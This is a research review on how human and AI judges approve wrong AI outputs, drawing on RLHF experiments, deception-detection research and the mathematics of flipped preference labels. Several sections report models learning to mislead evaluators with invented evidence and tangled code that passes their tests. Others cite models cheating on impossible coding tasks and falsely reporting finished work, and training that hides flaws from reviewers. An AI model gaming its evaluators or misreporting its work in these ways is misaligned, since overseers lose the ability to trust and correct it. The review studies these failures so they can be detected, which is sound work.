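Experts did much better in a more controlled setting. In *Predicting Experimental Results*, DellaVigna and Pope (2018) asked academics to forecast how 15 incentives and psychological treatments would affect people's effort on a task. The average expert forecast was close to the results and beat 96% of the individual forecasts, as one would expect if individual errors were largely noise. However, experts were no better than non-experts at ranking the treatments, and senior or highly cited academics were no more accurate than other academics.

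### Overriding a recommendation

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied bail judges who could override an algorithm's recommendations. The cases came from one US city, starting in October 2016, according to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*. Nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released, so the researchers developed statistical methods to allow for the missing outcomes. They found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most made overrides no better than random. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness.

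Doing worse than the algorithm is much easier than doing worse than random. Suppose an algorithm's yes/no recommendations are right 80% of the time. A judge who overrides it at random will be right in 20% of the overrides. A more perceptive judge might pick cases in which the algorithm is wrong 40% of the time, twice the random rate, but most of these overrides still replace a right answer with a wrong one. A judge is selecting cases worse than randomly only if less than 20% of the overrides are right.

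The same arithmetic applies to people who correct an AI system that is usually right. Even people with real skill at spotting its errors can make its answers worse on average, unless they change only the answers that are more likely wrong than right.

### Research proposals written by AI

Earlier research had found that reviewers judged AI-written research ideas more novel than ideas from human experts. *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025) is the study most directly relevant to experts who assess AI-written proposals. In it, 43 expert researchers carried out randomly assigned ideas, some from experts and some from a language model, and reviewers scored the ideas before and after. The table gives the average changes in score, as listed in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026).

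| Rating | Change for AI ideas | Change for human ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | −1.05 | −0.01 |
| Excitement | −1.76 | +0.08 |
| Effectiveness | −1.88 | −0.05 |
| Overall | −1.98 | −0.63 |

After the experiments, scores for AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for human ideas on all four ratings. Reviewers had expected the AI ideas to be more effective (6.00 to 4.83). Afterwards they rated the human ideas as more effective (4.78 to 4.13), but that difference was not statistically significant. The reviewers' initial preference for the AI ideas was therefore unfounded, but the study doesn't establish that the human ideas were more effective. The later scores were also human ratings, although reviewers could now base them on experimental results.

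The way the AI ideas were selected may explain some of their fall. The system generated 4,000 rough ideas per topic and ran a tournament to find the most promising. Such selection, like training for approval, tends to favour ideas that look better than they are. The human experts had no comparable pool to choose from.

Experts' approval of an AI-written research plan, given before they see any results, is only weak evidence that the plan will work. Whether their approval counts against the plan is still unknown, and finding out would take a lot of work. If experts picked the better of two proposals only 40% of the time, an experiment would need about 200 pairs to have a good chance of distinguishing their choices from random guesses. Wen and colleagues also tested their model on 33 pairs, each comparing a new, unpublished idea with an existing method. Researchers spent an average of 103 hours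 carrying out each new idea. At that rate, 200 pairs would take more than 20,000 hours. AI agents could do some of this work, but *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) notes that they can propose experiments faster than they can run them.

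## How often do people approve wrong AI answers?

In experiments that measured how often people approve wrong AI answers, the rate was between about 30% and 70%. People usually approved right answers more often than wrong ones, so they were poor judges but better than random. The most likely exception is a 2024 experiment on RLHF, where people apparently approved wrong answers more often than right ones in one of the three training set-ups.

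### People's verdicts before and after RLHF

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how well people could judge a model's outputs before and after RLHF. They used a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to answer questions and a DeepSeek model of the same size to write programs. Both were ordinary research models at the time and are far weaker than current systems.

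The questions came from the QuALITY dataset and were about passages several thousand words long. Each question had two options, the right answer and the most popular wrong one, and the model chose one and argued for it. Thirty-five freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, then had three minutes to decide which option was right, and could consult the passage. The programming problems came from APPS, and a program counted as right only if it passed every test for its problem (34 on average). Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests.

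These judges were more careful than many of the people whose ratings go into RLHF. Wen and colleagues hired 45 readers and 20 programmers and kept only those who did well enough in a practice round. They dropped several readers for blindly agreeing with the model. They paid more for correct verdicts and didn't tell the judges whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

The experiment used three automatic scores as rewards in RLHF:

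- For questions, a task-specific reward model predicted people's verdicts on earlier answers and arguments of the same kind.
- Also for questions, a general reward model predicted preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the answers of two chatbots.
- For programming, a program earned a reward if it passed the two easiest tests. In a pilot, evaluators had typically written two or three simple tests per program, and this reward matched human verdicts (correlation 0.59) almost as well as the verdicts of different people matched each other (0.63).

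People made more errors after RLHF in all three set-ups. The last column of the table gives estimates of discrimination, derived below.

| Set-up | Error rate | False approval rate | Estimated discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% | +0.14 → −0.17 |
| Questions, general reward | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% | +0.18 → +0.04 |
| Programming | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% | +0.36 → +0.10 |

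Overall approval rose by 6.0, 9.4 and 14.3 percentage points respectively, while correctness barely changed. With the general reward, nearly all of the extra approval went to wrong answers. Correctness fell by 1.8 points, the judges' error rate rose by 7.4 and approval rose by 9.4, which implies that the share of all answers that were wrong but approved rose by 9.3 points, and the share that were right and approved by only 0.1.

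After RLHF, error rates rose for 71% of judges with the task-specific reward, 76% with the general reward and 90% in programming, so a few gullible judges can't explain the change. People also tried at least as hard as before. The readers used their full three minutes both before and after RLHF, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the post-RLHF programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

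The outputs were harder to check after RLHF. Before it, the model's arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves or quoted irrelevant passages. Afterwards, the arguments were more consistent and cited more convincing evidence, some of it invented. The model's programs were also more tangled and more likely to pass the tests that people wrote. In one example, the program from before RLHF passed 58.3% of the full tests but failed the first test its evaluator wrote. The later program passed only 26.8% of the full tests but passed every test its evaluator wrote.

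Wen and colleagues also used the same method to train the models on true correctness, and had people judge outputs for 160 of the 250 questions in each task. Correctness improved, and false approval rose much less than it had under the imperfect rewards. The smaller rise suggests that rewarding approval, rather than the training method itself, caused most of the increase in false approval. On the reading questions, people often found the model's explanations unconvincing and said they were unsure.

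### Is a 58.5% error rate worse than random?

An error rate above 50% could just mean that most of the answers were wrong. If only 20% of answers were right, a judge who approved 65.1% of all answers at random would be wrong 59% of the time, about as often as the people in the experiment.

To separate the two explanations, let c be the share of answers that are right, E the error rate and F the false approval rate. Errors consist of wrong answers that people approve, which make up (1 − c)F of all answers, and right answers that people reject, which make up the remaining E − (1 − c)F. Dividing the second quantity by c gives the rejection rate for right answers. Subtracting that from 1 gives their approval rate, and subtracting F as well gives

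discrimination = 1 − 2F + (F − E)/c.

With E = 0.585 and F = 0.651, this comes to −0.302 + 0.066/c, which is negative whenever more than about 22% of the answers are right.

The true share of right answers was almost certainly much higher. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll put the original model's correctness on the reading questions at about 52% before RLHF and 50% after training with the general reward. The task-specific training started from the same model and also barely changed correctness. If half of the answers were right, people approved about 48% of the right answers and 65% of the wrong ones, a discrimination of −0.17.

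At c = 0.5 the formula reduces to 1 − 2E, so the estimate no longer depends on the false approval rate. This is useful because Wen and colleagues calculated that rate only from questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF, and these may have been unusually hard. The programming estimates do depend on the false approval rate, because they assume that 35% of the programs were right, the figure Chandna and colleagues measured before RLHF.

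The reversal could still partly be luck. If each of the 250 answers received one verdict, the error rate is uncertain by at least six percentage points either way. The margin may be nearer eight points, because Wen and colleagues sampled some kinds of question more heavily than others and then reweighted the results. With a margin of eight points, the lower end of the interval is only just above 50%. The reversal was also the worst of three results, and in the other two set-ups people could still tell right answers from wrong ones slightly better than chance. The evidence that RLHF made people worse at judging these outputs is much stronger than the evidence that it made them worse than random.

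### Did ordinary RLHF cause this?

Wen and colleagues presented the misleading outputs as an unintended result of standard training. Chandna and colleagues dispute this after examining the code. They found that training had cut the reading passages, which average about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), to 482. According to GPT-4o, some 86% to 88% of the shortened passages lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward models did not receive the passages at all. Training therefore gave the model little chance to learn to answer correctly, and strongly rewarded answers that sounded right. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the original training with the general reward, the model chose the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

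They then gave both the model and the general reward model the full passages, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1 and had the model reason step by step. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during RLHF. When they removed the added text but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to guessing but didn't fall as the reward rose. This suggests that the older model or some other detail of the training also contributed to the original result, which they blame entirely on the missing text.

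The programming experiment has a milder version of this issue. About a third of the problem descriptions were cut short, and the model could write at most 384 tokens, which may have led to dense programs that are hard to read. Chandna and colleagues doubt that this explains most of the effect on programmers.

Chandna and colleagues published their critique with a reply from researchers on the original paper, who say that shortened inputs are common in popular training software. The researchers withheld the passages from the reward model on purpose, to imitate people who don't have time to check a long text. Withholding them is a reasonable way to model tasks that people can't check, but the paper didn't mention it, and readers took the set-up for ordinary RLHF. A developer who had the passages would normally give them to the reward model.

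The critique concerns how the model became misleading, and the people in the experiment did make those errors. But it makes the negative discrimination harder to explain. If a model can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones, its arguments for both should be about equally persuasive. Better rhetoric would then raise approval of both and push discrimination towards zero. For discrimination to fall below zero, people have to become less willing to approve right answers or especially willing to approve wrong ones. Judging by the figures, approval of right answers fell by roughly ten percentage points under the task-specific reward. Neither paper explains why, though chance may be part of the reason.

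Chandna and colleagues tested only one of the three rewards and didn't repeat the human part of the study, so we still don't know how often people would approve wrong answers from the repaired model. A model that is right 72% of the time gives fewer wrong answers, but those could be just as convincing. The same question is open for the much stronger models people use today.

### Checking a system that is usually right

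People who check a good AI system know it is usually right, which gives them a reason to trust it even when they can't follow its answer. Recchia and colleagues studied this in 106 UK freelancers, who each judged 48 two-choice questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. GPT-4 had answered 75% of the questions correctly, and the researchers told participants it was right "most of the time, but not all of the time". Participants estimated the probability of each option before seeing GPT-4's answer, after seeing it, and again after about 20 minutes of online research without AI tools.

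Doing research made people more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones. Many took a lack of evidence against an answer as support for it. One participant who had looked into a wrong answer wrote, "The only conclusion I could come to was that AI was correct." On average, research also raised the probability people gave to the right option. But becoming more confident in everything GPT-4 said would have the same effect, because three-quarters of its answers were right.

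Half of the participants also received research questions that GPT-4 had suggested to help them check its answer. These didn't improve accuracy, which was 73% with them and 74% without. Experts reviewed the suggestions for the 12 questions that GPT-4 had answered incorrectly and thought only 39% of those suggestions would steer a non-expert towards the right answer.

These people were not worse than random. They scored 74%, and accepting every answer would have scored 75%. Even if they accepted every wrong answer, they must have accepted nearly 99% of the right ones, so their discrimination can't have been lower than about −0.01 (or −0.03 in the group with the research questions). It was probably positive, because their odds on GPT-4's answer grew by about twice as large a factor from first estimate to last when the answer was right as when it was wrong. But whatever skill they had at spotting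 errors was too little to improve on accepting every answer from a system that was usually right.

An earlier study by Recchia and colleagues allows a more direct estimate. Each of 192 people discussed four questions with GPT-3.5, which had answered three of the four correctly when the researchers tested it beforehand. Participants reached the right answer on 72 of the 192 questions it had got wrong, and the wrong answer on the other 62.5%. Their overall accuracy of 71% implies that they accepted about 82% of its right answers, which gives a discrimination of about +0.20. This figure somewhat overstates their skill, because in 20 of the 72 cases GPT-3.5 switched to supporting the right answer during the conversation.

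Before the conversation, half of the participants read arguments that GPT-3.5 had written for both options. They moved less towards its original answer than the others, and they were significantly more accurate on the questions it had got wrong. Their overall accuracy was 73%, against 69% for the others, but the planned test showed no significant effect on accuracy. The improvement on questions GPT-3.5 got wrong came from an unplanned analysis. It suggests that an argument for the other side, which debate also provides, makes people defer less, and that this helps most when the system is wrong.

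These results are less encouraging than an earlier experiment by Bowman and colleagues (2022), in which people talking to an AI model answered difficult questions better than either people or the model alone. They thought that cross-examining the model had helped. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed 399 of the conversations about factual questions and found that people who answered correctly had sent fewer messages (4.5 on average, compared with 5.6 for those who answered incorrectly). Accuracy was highest when people sent no messages. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people often answered from their own knowledge when they could and otherwise accepted the model's answer.

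Harder questions probably also lead to longer conversations, so the pattern doesn't show that questioning the model did harm. But if Recchia and colleagues are right, the success depended on people knowing things the model didn't. Someone who follows this strategy approves every wrong answer on subjects they know nothing about. As models improve, users will be able to correct fewer of the models' mistakes from memory.

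### Answers that please

People may rate answers highly for qualities that have little to do with being right. *Human feedback is not gold standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) examined whether people's preferences give more weight to features that are easy to judge, such as complex language, than to factual accuracy, which takes effort to check. Wen and colleagues cite this and other work from 2023 as evidence that people approve flawed answers that sound assertive, flatter the user or are very long.

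*Machine Bullshit* (2025) compared a model before and after RLHF, looking for four kinds of misleading language: empty rhetoric, vague qualifiers, unverified claims and paltering (using true statements to create a false impression). After RLHF, more than 80% of responses earned the top satisfaction score, a 48% increase, but all four kinds of misleading language also became more common on a test called Marketplace.

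This comparison doesn't establish that evaluators preferred the misleading responses, because RLHF may also have made the model clearer or more helpful. An experiment could show that people favour flattering or confident errors over correct answers only by offering both and counting their choices. The detective-story debates of Liu and colleagues came closer to this, but the manipulative rhetoric in them supported the truth as often as it opposed it.

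Replacing people with AI judges doesn't remove the problem of false approval, because AI judges can also approve a pleasant conversation that ends in the wrong action. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026), AI agents handled simulated customer requests for an airline and a shop, and human annotators confirmed 11 cases in which the agent had changed a customer's records against company policy. In one example, the agent cancels a booking it should have refused to cancel, and the AI judge passes the polite exchange. The main AI judge passed 10 or 11 of the 11 cases, and a stronger one passed 6. Given the policy document, the stronger judge caught all 11 but also rejected most of the cases the agent had handled correctly. A simple rule that checked whether the task called for a change and whether one had occurred also caught all 11.

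### Inconsistent ratings that lean one way

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found that discarding the most erratic raters shifted the results in a particular direction. If people's errors were pure noise, this would only have made the results more precise. They looked for people who had given very different scores to identical or similar items in two datasets of human ratings. One person had rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on different occasions. Another had rated one request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor 100 for harmfulness and a differently worded version 0.

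In the dataset of harm ratings, the less consistent half of the raters scored prompts about 13 points lower than the more consistent half. Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistent raters tend to be more permissive.

Carelessness could produce the same pattern. Someone who clicks at random on a scale from 0 to 100 will average about 50, so random clicking looks like leniency if most prompts deserve much higher scores. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that even people who pass attention checks are inconsistent. Whatever the cause, averaging over more of these raters won't remove the bias.

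The bias doesn't make these raters worse than random either. Harmfulness has no agreed ground truth here, and the consistent raters may have been too strict. Being equally lenient about everything would be only a response bias. Ghafouri and colleagues also examined four pairs of prompts in which they judged one prompt to be clearly more harmful. Raters scored the pair in the wrong order by more than 15 points only 7.9% of the time.

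## Why would a judge's errors point away from the truth?

Random error can make a judge useless, but not worse than random. Suppose a judge approves 80% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, then starts deciding half of the cases by tossing a coin. The approval rates become 65% and 40%, so discrimination falls from +0.50 to +0.25. If the judge tosses a coin for every case, discrimination falls to zero.

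A judge who does worse than random must be approving wrong answers for some reason that applies less often to right ones. A cue that usually indicates truth may indicate error in the cases being judged. People may defer to a source most where it is least reliable. Or training may remove the errors the judge would have caught and leave the ones the judge likes.

### A cue that points the wrong way

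Psychologists use the lens model, which Egon Brunswik set out in 1952, to study how people make judgments from cues. A judge can't observe directly whether a speaker is lying, so the judge relies on cues such as the amount of detail in the story. The model compares each cue's correlation with actual lying to its correlation with the judge's verdicts. For detail, these correlations are −0.20 and −0.37. Liars give somewhat fewer details, and judges treat a lack of detail as a stronger sign of lying than it is.

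Hartwig and Bond (2011), in *Why Do Lie-Catchers Fail?*, used this model to find out whether people rely on the wrong cues or whether the cues themselves are weak. They measured accuracy as the correlation between verdicts and the truth, so zero is guessing and a negative value is worse than random. In the lens model, it is a product of three numbers:

accuracy = R_lying × R_verdict × G.

R_lying is how well a statistical formula can predict lying from the cues, and R_verdict is how well a similar formula can predict the judges' verdicts from them. G is the correlation between the two sets of predictions, so it measures how well the judges' use of the cues matches what the cues really indicate. R_lying and R_verdict cannot be negative, so accuracy can fall below zero only if G does. (This assumes that whatever the two formulas leave unexplained is uncorrelated.)

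Pooling the available studies, Hartwig and Bond got

0.21 = 0.36 × 0.63 × 0.93.

G, which measures how closely judges' use of cues matches the cues' actual relation to lying, is close to 1, so weak cues limit accuracy much more than reliance on the wrong cues does. Using the cues perfectly (G = 1) would raise accuracy only from 0.21 to 0.23. In lens-model studies of other kinds of judgement, cues predict the truth with an average correlation of 0.80. If cues predicted lying that well, the same judges would reach an accuracy of 0.47.

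Hartwig and Bond inferred G from the other numbers, which came from different sets of studies. If the unexplained parts are as correlated as they are in other fields, G is between 0.73 and 0.86. Levine (2022), in *Content, context, cues, and demeanor in deception detection*, objects that cues occur together and that treating them as independent can produce spurious results. The formulas behind G can allow for overlapping cues, so his objection applies more to the comparisons of single cues. Neither problem seems large enough to make G negative.

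Across the 57 cues in the single-cue comparisons, those more strongly associated with lying tended to be more strongly associated with verdicts of lying (a correlation of 0.59). Hartwig and Bond found no cue that reliably indicated honesty but that judges took as a sign of lying. People's accounts of how they spot lies are misleading. In a survey of 58 countries, the most common belief in 51 of them was that liars avert their gaze, yet eye contact correlated only weakly with actual verdicts (−0.15).

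These are averages, and in a particular set of speakers, the cues that judges associate with lying can still be associated with telling the truth. For 25 sets, Hartwig and Bond could compare how cues related to actual lying with how they related to judges' verdicts on the same people. The two patterns matched in 22 of the sets, but the correlation between them ranged from −0.68 to +0.97 across all 25. Judges were more accurate in sets where the patterns matched more closely. Some of the negative correlations may be due to chance, since a study needed only three cues to qualify.

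Experimenters can also reverse a cue on purpose. *Does Biasing Nonverbal Information Deteriorate* describes two experiments in which truth-tellers looked away and liars held their gaze. Judges told to consider only how detailed each statement was did better than judges given no guidance, but the misleading gaze still affected them somewhat. In *Diagnostic Utility*, Levine, Blair and Clare subtly changed the interviewer's questions across six experiments, which moved accuracy predictably above chance (to over 70% in three of them) or below it. So whoever controls what a judge sees can also influence whether the cues lead the judge toward the truth or away from it.

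### Questions that most people get wrong

Venice is further north than Toronto. People who get this wrong are using a good cue rather than guessing. Canada mostly lies north of Italy, so choosing the Canadian city gives the right answer for most pairs of Canadian and Italian cities, but the wrong answer for Toronto and Venice.

In *Subjective Confidence in One's Answers*, Koriat (2008) gave 41 students 105 two-option general-knowledge questions, some deliberately misleading. On 13 questions, a significant majority chose the wrong answer. Luck alone would produce only one or two such questions, so most of the 13 probably reflect shared misconceptions. The students got 22.9% of these questions right, although their average confidence was 69.2%.

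On the 13 commonly misjudged questions, the students also tended to be more confident when they were wrong, and they chose the wrong answers faster than the right ones. Confidence and accuracy had a correlation of −0.24 within each person's answers to these questions, compared with +0.47 on the 35 questions that a significant majority got right. The better-informed half of the students showed the same pattern.

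Koriat argues that people bring several considerations to mind, choose the option that most of them favour, and feel confident if the considerations agree. Different people draw on much the same considerations, so they tend to be more confident in popular answers. Confidence is a guide to correctness only because popular answers are usually right. *When Reality Is Out of Focus* (Koriat, 2018) brought together 16 experiments on subjects including geography, line lengths, memory and other people's preferences. In all of them, people were more confident when they were right, except on misleading items, where they were more confident when they were wrong. Deferring to the more confident of two people therefore makes answers worse on questions that most people get wrong, as Koriat found in *When Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2015).

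Questions on which people reliably score below chance are rare in ordinary life, and Koriat points out that it is hard to assemble a large set of them. When researchers choose questions informally, people often score only a little above 50%, partly because researchers like tricky questions. In one experiment that Koriat cites, accuracy was 52.9% on informally chosen questions and 71.7% on a representative sample. In his own work, people who compared the populations of randomly chosen European countries were right 79.5% of the time.

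Koriat also picked out the 13 questions using the answers, so they don't show that students are worse than random at general knowledge. But someone could sometimes use a reversed cue to identify such a subset in advance. A person who knows that southern Ontario is at about the same latitude as northern Italy could distrust popular opinion on a whole class of city pairs without looking up each one.

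### Deferring to a source that is usually right

Someone who accepts every answer from an AI system is wrong whenever the system is, but their discrimination is zero. Deference makes it negative only if people defer more when the system is wrong. This can happen even if they notice nothing about individual answers, because hard questions can make the system less reliable and people more dependent on it. Suppose half of the questions are easy and half are hard. The system is right on 95% of the easy ones, and people accept 85% of its answers to them, whether right or wrong. It is right on only 40% of the hard ones, and people accept 95% of its answers, again whether right or wrong, because they don't know the answers themselves. Overall, they accept 88% of the right answers and 94% of the wrong ones, a discrimination of −0.06.

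*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports on 122 questions on which an AI model had low confidence. The model got 76 of them wrong, and people who saw its outputs adopted its wrong answers more often than not. Developers can identify these questions in advance from the model's confidence, and deferring to the model on them usually leads to the wrong answer.

Yet seeing the outputs did not make people less accurate, even on the 76 questions that the model got wrong. On those, they were 5.3 percentage points more accurate than people without help, a difference that could be due to chance. On the other 46 questions, they were 17.4 points more accurate. Many of those who adopted a wrong answer would presumably have been wrong anyway. The harm was that people added little of their own on the questions the model got wrong.

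Deference can do more damage when people see the system's conclusion. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people checked facts with an AI assistant when its confidence was low. Some forms of help raised accuracy most when the assistant was right but also lowered it most when the assistant was wrong, so they brought no overall gain. Showing only search results and evidence worked better. This raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the assistant's judgement was right, and did not lower it when the judgement was wrong (64.0%, against 61.5% without help). The researchers suggest that the evidence may have been sound even when the assistant drew the wrong conclusion.

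People don't always defer to AI systems, either. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) describes reviewers who checked legal requirements in cases where a court may rule against someone who never responded to a lawsuit. They caught most of the AI system's mistakes, and its correct recommendations helped them more than following its incorrect ones hurt them. They checked one requirement at a time, which may have made errors easier to spot than in a long answer.

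### When training removes only the visible flaws

A judge can also become worse than random because the outputs change. Suppose 60% of a system's outputs are right, and a judge approves 80% of those. Three quarters of the wrong outputs have visible flaws, which the judge catches 90% of the time. The other quarter have hidden flaws, which the judge catches only 10% of the time. The false approval rate is then

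0.75 × 0.10 + 0.25 × 0.90 = 0.30,

so discrimination is +0.50. Accuracy is 0.60 × 0.80 + 0.40 × 0.70 = 76%.

Now the developers train the system on the judge's approval, while the judge's standards stay the same. In the worst case, the system learns to turn every visible flaw into a hidden one. In a better case, it learns to fix every visible flaw, so only the outputs with hidden flaws remain wrong.

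| | Before training | Flaws hidden | Flaws fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right outputs | 60% | 60% | 90% |
| False approval rate | 30% | 90% | 90% |
| Discrimination | +0.50 | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| Judge's accuracy | 76% | 52% | 73% |
| Outputs approved | 60% | 84% | 81% |
| Outputs both wrong and approved | 12% | 36% | 9% |

Discrimination ends at −0.10 in both cases, but hiding the flaws triples the share of outputs that are wrong and approved, while fixing them reduces it. A judge who tests as worse than random on a trained system may therefore have trained it well. The approval rate is also nearly the same in both cases, so developers who watch only that number can't tell which one they are in.

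Discrimination turns negative in this example only when more than 87.5% of the wrong outputs have hidden flaws. The judge must also approve those outputs more often than right ones. If the judge couldn't tell the two apart, approval would be 80% for both, and discrimination could fall to zero but not below. In the example, the judge approves 90% of the outputs with hidden flaws, so something about them must appeal to the judge more than the right outputs do. This might happen because a wrong answer doesn't have to be true, so it can take whatever form the judge prefers. A false experimental result can be clean, for instance, even if the true one is messy and full of qualifications.

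Training may also make right outputs more appealing. If it raised their approval rate from 80% to 95%, discrimination would be +0.05 even if every flaw were hidden.

### The argument about automated research

Bowkis and colleagues apply this reasoning to AI systems that carry out alignment research, which aims to make AI behave as people intend. They distinguish "crisp" tasks, such as proving a theorem, from "fuzzy" ones that lack clear criteria for success. People judge some fuzzy tasks well, such as whether a picture contains a bus, but judge others badly. Bowkis and colleagues think safety research depends heavily on the ones people judge badly, because researchers can't safely release a powerful system just to see whether it causes harm.

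Bowkis and colleagues argue that training an AI for approval leaves the errors that reviewers overlook, and that further training may make those errors even harder to spot. They also argue that AI-written research is optimised more for approval than human research is, although human researchers try to convince reviewers too.

Reviewers might miss an AI system's errors for other reasons too. Some mistakes may be unlike any that people make. For example, an AI system doing research might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model under test that it is being tested. AI systems may also use arguments that people can't follow, or produce more work than people can review carefully. But these problems mostly leave reviewers unable to tell correct work from incorrect work, which moves discrimination towards zero. Of the reasons discussed here, optimisation for approval is the most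 likely to push it below zero.

The paper makes an argument but reports no experiment of its own. It cites tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported having finished such tasks in 29% of samples. These results show that models sometimes present failure as success. They don't show that reviewers are fooled, and Bowkis and colleagues say many such errors are still fairly easy to catch. The experiment in which false approval rose after RLHF supports their argument more directly. They say AI-written research could contain more errors after review than comparable human research, which could be true even if reviewers were still better than random. They don't claim that reviewers would prefer wrong research to right research.

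One reply is that right answers are easier to defend, because they should pass any sound check, while every check is another chance to expose a wrong answer. Suppose right answers always pass, and each check has a 10% chance of exposing a hidden flaw in a wrong one. Ten independent checks would expose the flaw 65% of the time. This works only if the checks are independent, because checks that rely on the same mistaken belief can all miss the same flaw.

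Another reply is that judges learn. In the worked example, even with every flaw hidden, the judge needs to catch only a little over 20% of them for discrimination to become positive again. Reviewers who find out about errors they missed could well improve that much, although further training might then produce new kinds of flaws. Bowkis and colleagues accept that science often corrects itself this way. Physicists widely believed that light travelled through an "aether" until experiments and then relativity changed their minds. But if people wrongly conclude that a powerful AI system is safe, they may release it before anyone discovers the mistake. This objection is strongest for the final decision to release a system. Many smaller errors, such as bugs in the code for an experiment, can be found earlier, before they do much harm.

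### Evidence that would separate the two cases

Testing these claims requires tasks that are hard for the judges but have known answers. Bowkis and colleagues suggest tasks that experts can judge and non-experts can't, or research problems solved after the AI model's training cutoff. Developers could train a model on non-experts' approval and have experts periodically check samples of its work, keeping the experts' verdicts out of training.

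If optimisation concentrates errors where reviewers miss them, the non-experts' approval rate for wrong outputs should rise towards their rate for right ones, and perhaps past it. If truth is easier to defend, the gap between the two rates should persist, and it should widen when reviewers have more time or more ways to check. The researchers would also have to report how many outputs were right at each stage, because reviewers' ability to tell right outputs from wrong ones can fall just as far when training fixes most of the flaws.

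To test whether judges adapt, the researchers could tell half of the non-experts which errors they had missed, then continue training a separate copy of the model against each half. The test would show adaptation only if the informed half stayed better than the other half at telling correct outputs from incorrect ones as the model adjusted to them. Even then, the result would apply only where someone can tell judges what they missed.

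Bowkis and colleagues also propose having one team instruct an AI system to hide errors in research papers while another team tries to find them with AI help. This would be simpler to run and would show which kinds of planted error escape review. But planted errors may differ from those that training produces, so a high catch rate would be weaker evidence than the same result from a model trained on the reviewers' approval.

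## What does training on human feedback do when the feedback is reversed?

Noise in human feedback slows training, but feedback that is wrong more than half the time trains a model to be wrong, and more of it makes the model worse. Few judges are likely to be wrong that often on every kind of case. The more realistic danger is a judge who is good on average but usually wrong on some kinds of case, because training can move a model towards those cases.

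### How choices become a reward

The standard RLHF formula linking preferences to rewards is known as the Bradley–Terry model. If judges prefer one answer to another with probability P, the formula puts the gap between the two answers' rewards at

gap = ln(P / (1 − P)).

If judges prefer the first answer 90% of the time, its reward should be 2.20 higher than the second's. The gap should be zero if they split evenly and negative if most of them prefer the second answer. Training adjusts the reward model until its gaps make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

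The reward model scores new answers by the features that the preferred answers had in common, which may be signs of accuracy or just things the judges liked. Some developers skip the reward model and use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model directly on the judges' choices but is based on the same formula.

### What flipped labels do to the reward

Let P be the probability that a judge picks the right one of two answers, and suppose that each recorded choice then flips with probability η, whatever the question. The record can favour the right answer in two ways. Either the judge picked it and the label stayed the same, or the judge picked the wrong answer and a flip corrected the record. Together these have probability

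P(1 − η) + (1 − P)η = P + (1 − 2P)η.

Subtracting one half from both sides shows what happens to the signal:

new probability − ½ = (1 − 2η)(P − ½).

Flipping each preference label with probability η multiplies the preference probability's distance from one half by 1 − 2η. Below η = 0.5, the signal is weaker but keeps its direction. At 0.5 it disappears, and above 0.5 it is reversed. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) prove in *ROPO* that a language model trained to the optimum with DPO reproduces exactly these altered probabilities. They assume that η is below 0.5, but the algebra is the same above it.

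The next table starts from P = 0.9, and its last column shows how a language model would behave after training on the resulting reward. Developers usually add a KL penalty, which discourages the model from drifting far from its starting point. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) uses the standard solution for this kind of training, which multiplies the model's starting odds of giving one answer instead of another by e^(β × gap). A larger β means stronger optimisation. The table assumes β = 5 and a model that is equally likely to give the right or the wrong answer before training.

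| Flip rate η | Right answer wins | Reward gap | Right answers after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | +2.20 | over 99.9% |
| 0.3 | 66% | +0.66 | 96% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0 | 50% |
| 0.6 | 42% | −0.32 | 17% |

When 30% of the labels are flipped, the trained model is still nearly always right, because strong optimisation makes up for the weaker signal. When 60% are flipped, the labels favour the wrong answer by only 58 to 42, but the same optimisation amplifies that preference until the model gives the wrong answer 83% of the time.

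More data would not help. At a flip rate of 0.6, a sample of 100 comparisons would favour the right answer by luck about one time in twenty, and a sample of 10,000 would almost never favour it.

Estimates of the share of noisy labels in real preference data are below one half. Liang and colleagues cite studies that found 20% to 40% of labels to be noisy. *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne, 2025) cites reports of over 25% inconsistent feedback in HH-RLHF, a widely used dataset from Anthropic. Both papers propose loss functions that are more robust to flipped labels, but they assume that fewer than half are wrong. The noise estimates are averages, so most labels could be wrong on some group of questions even if only 25% are wrong overall.

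### Picking the best of n answers

A reward model can also improve answers without further training the language model. In best-of-n selection, the language model writes n answers and the user gets the one the reward model scores highest. This makes it easy to calculate what a reversed score does.

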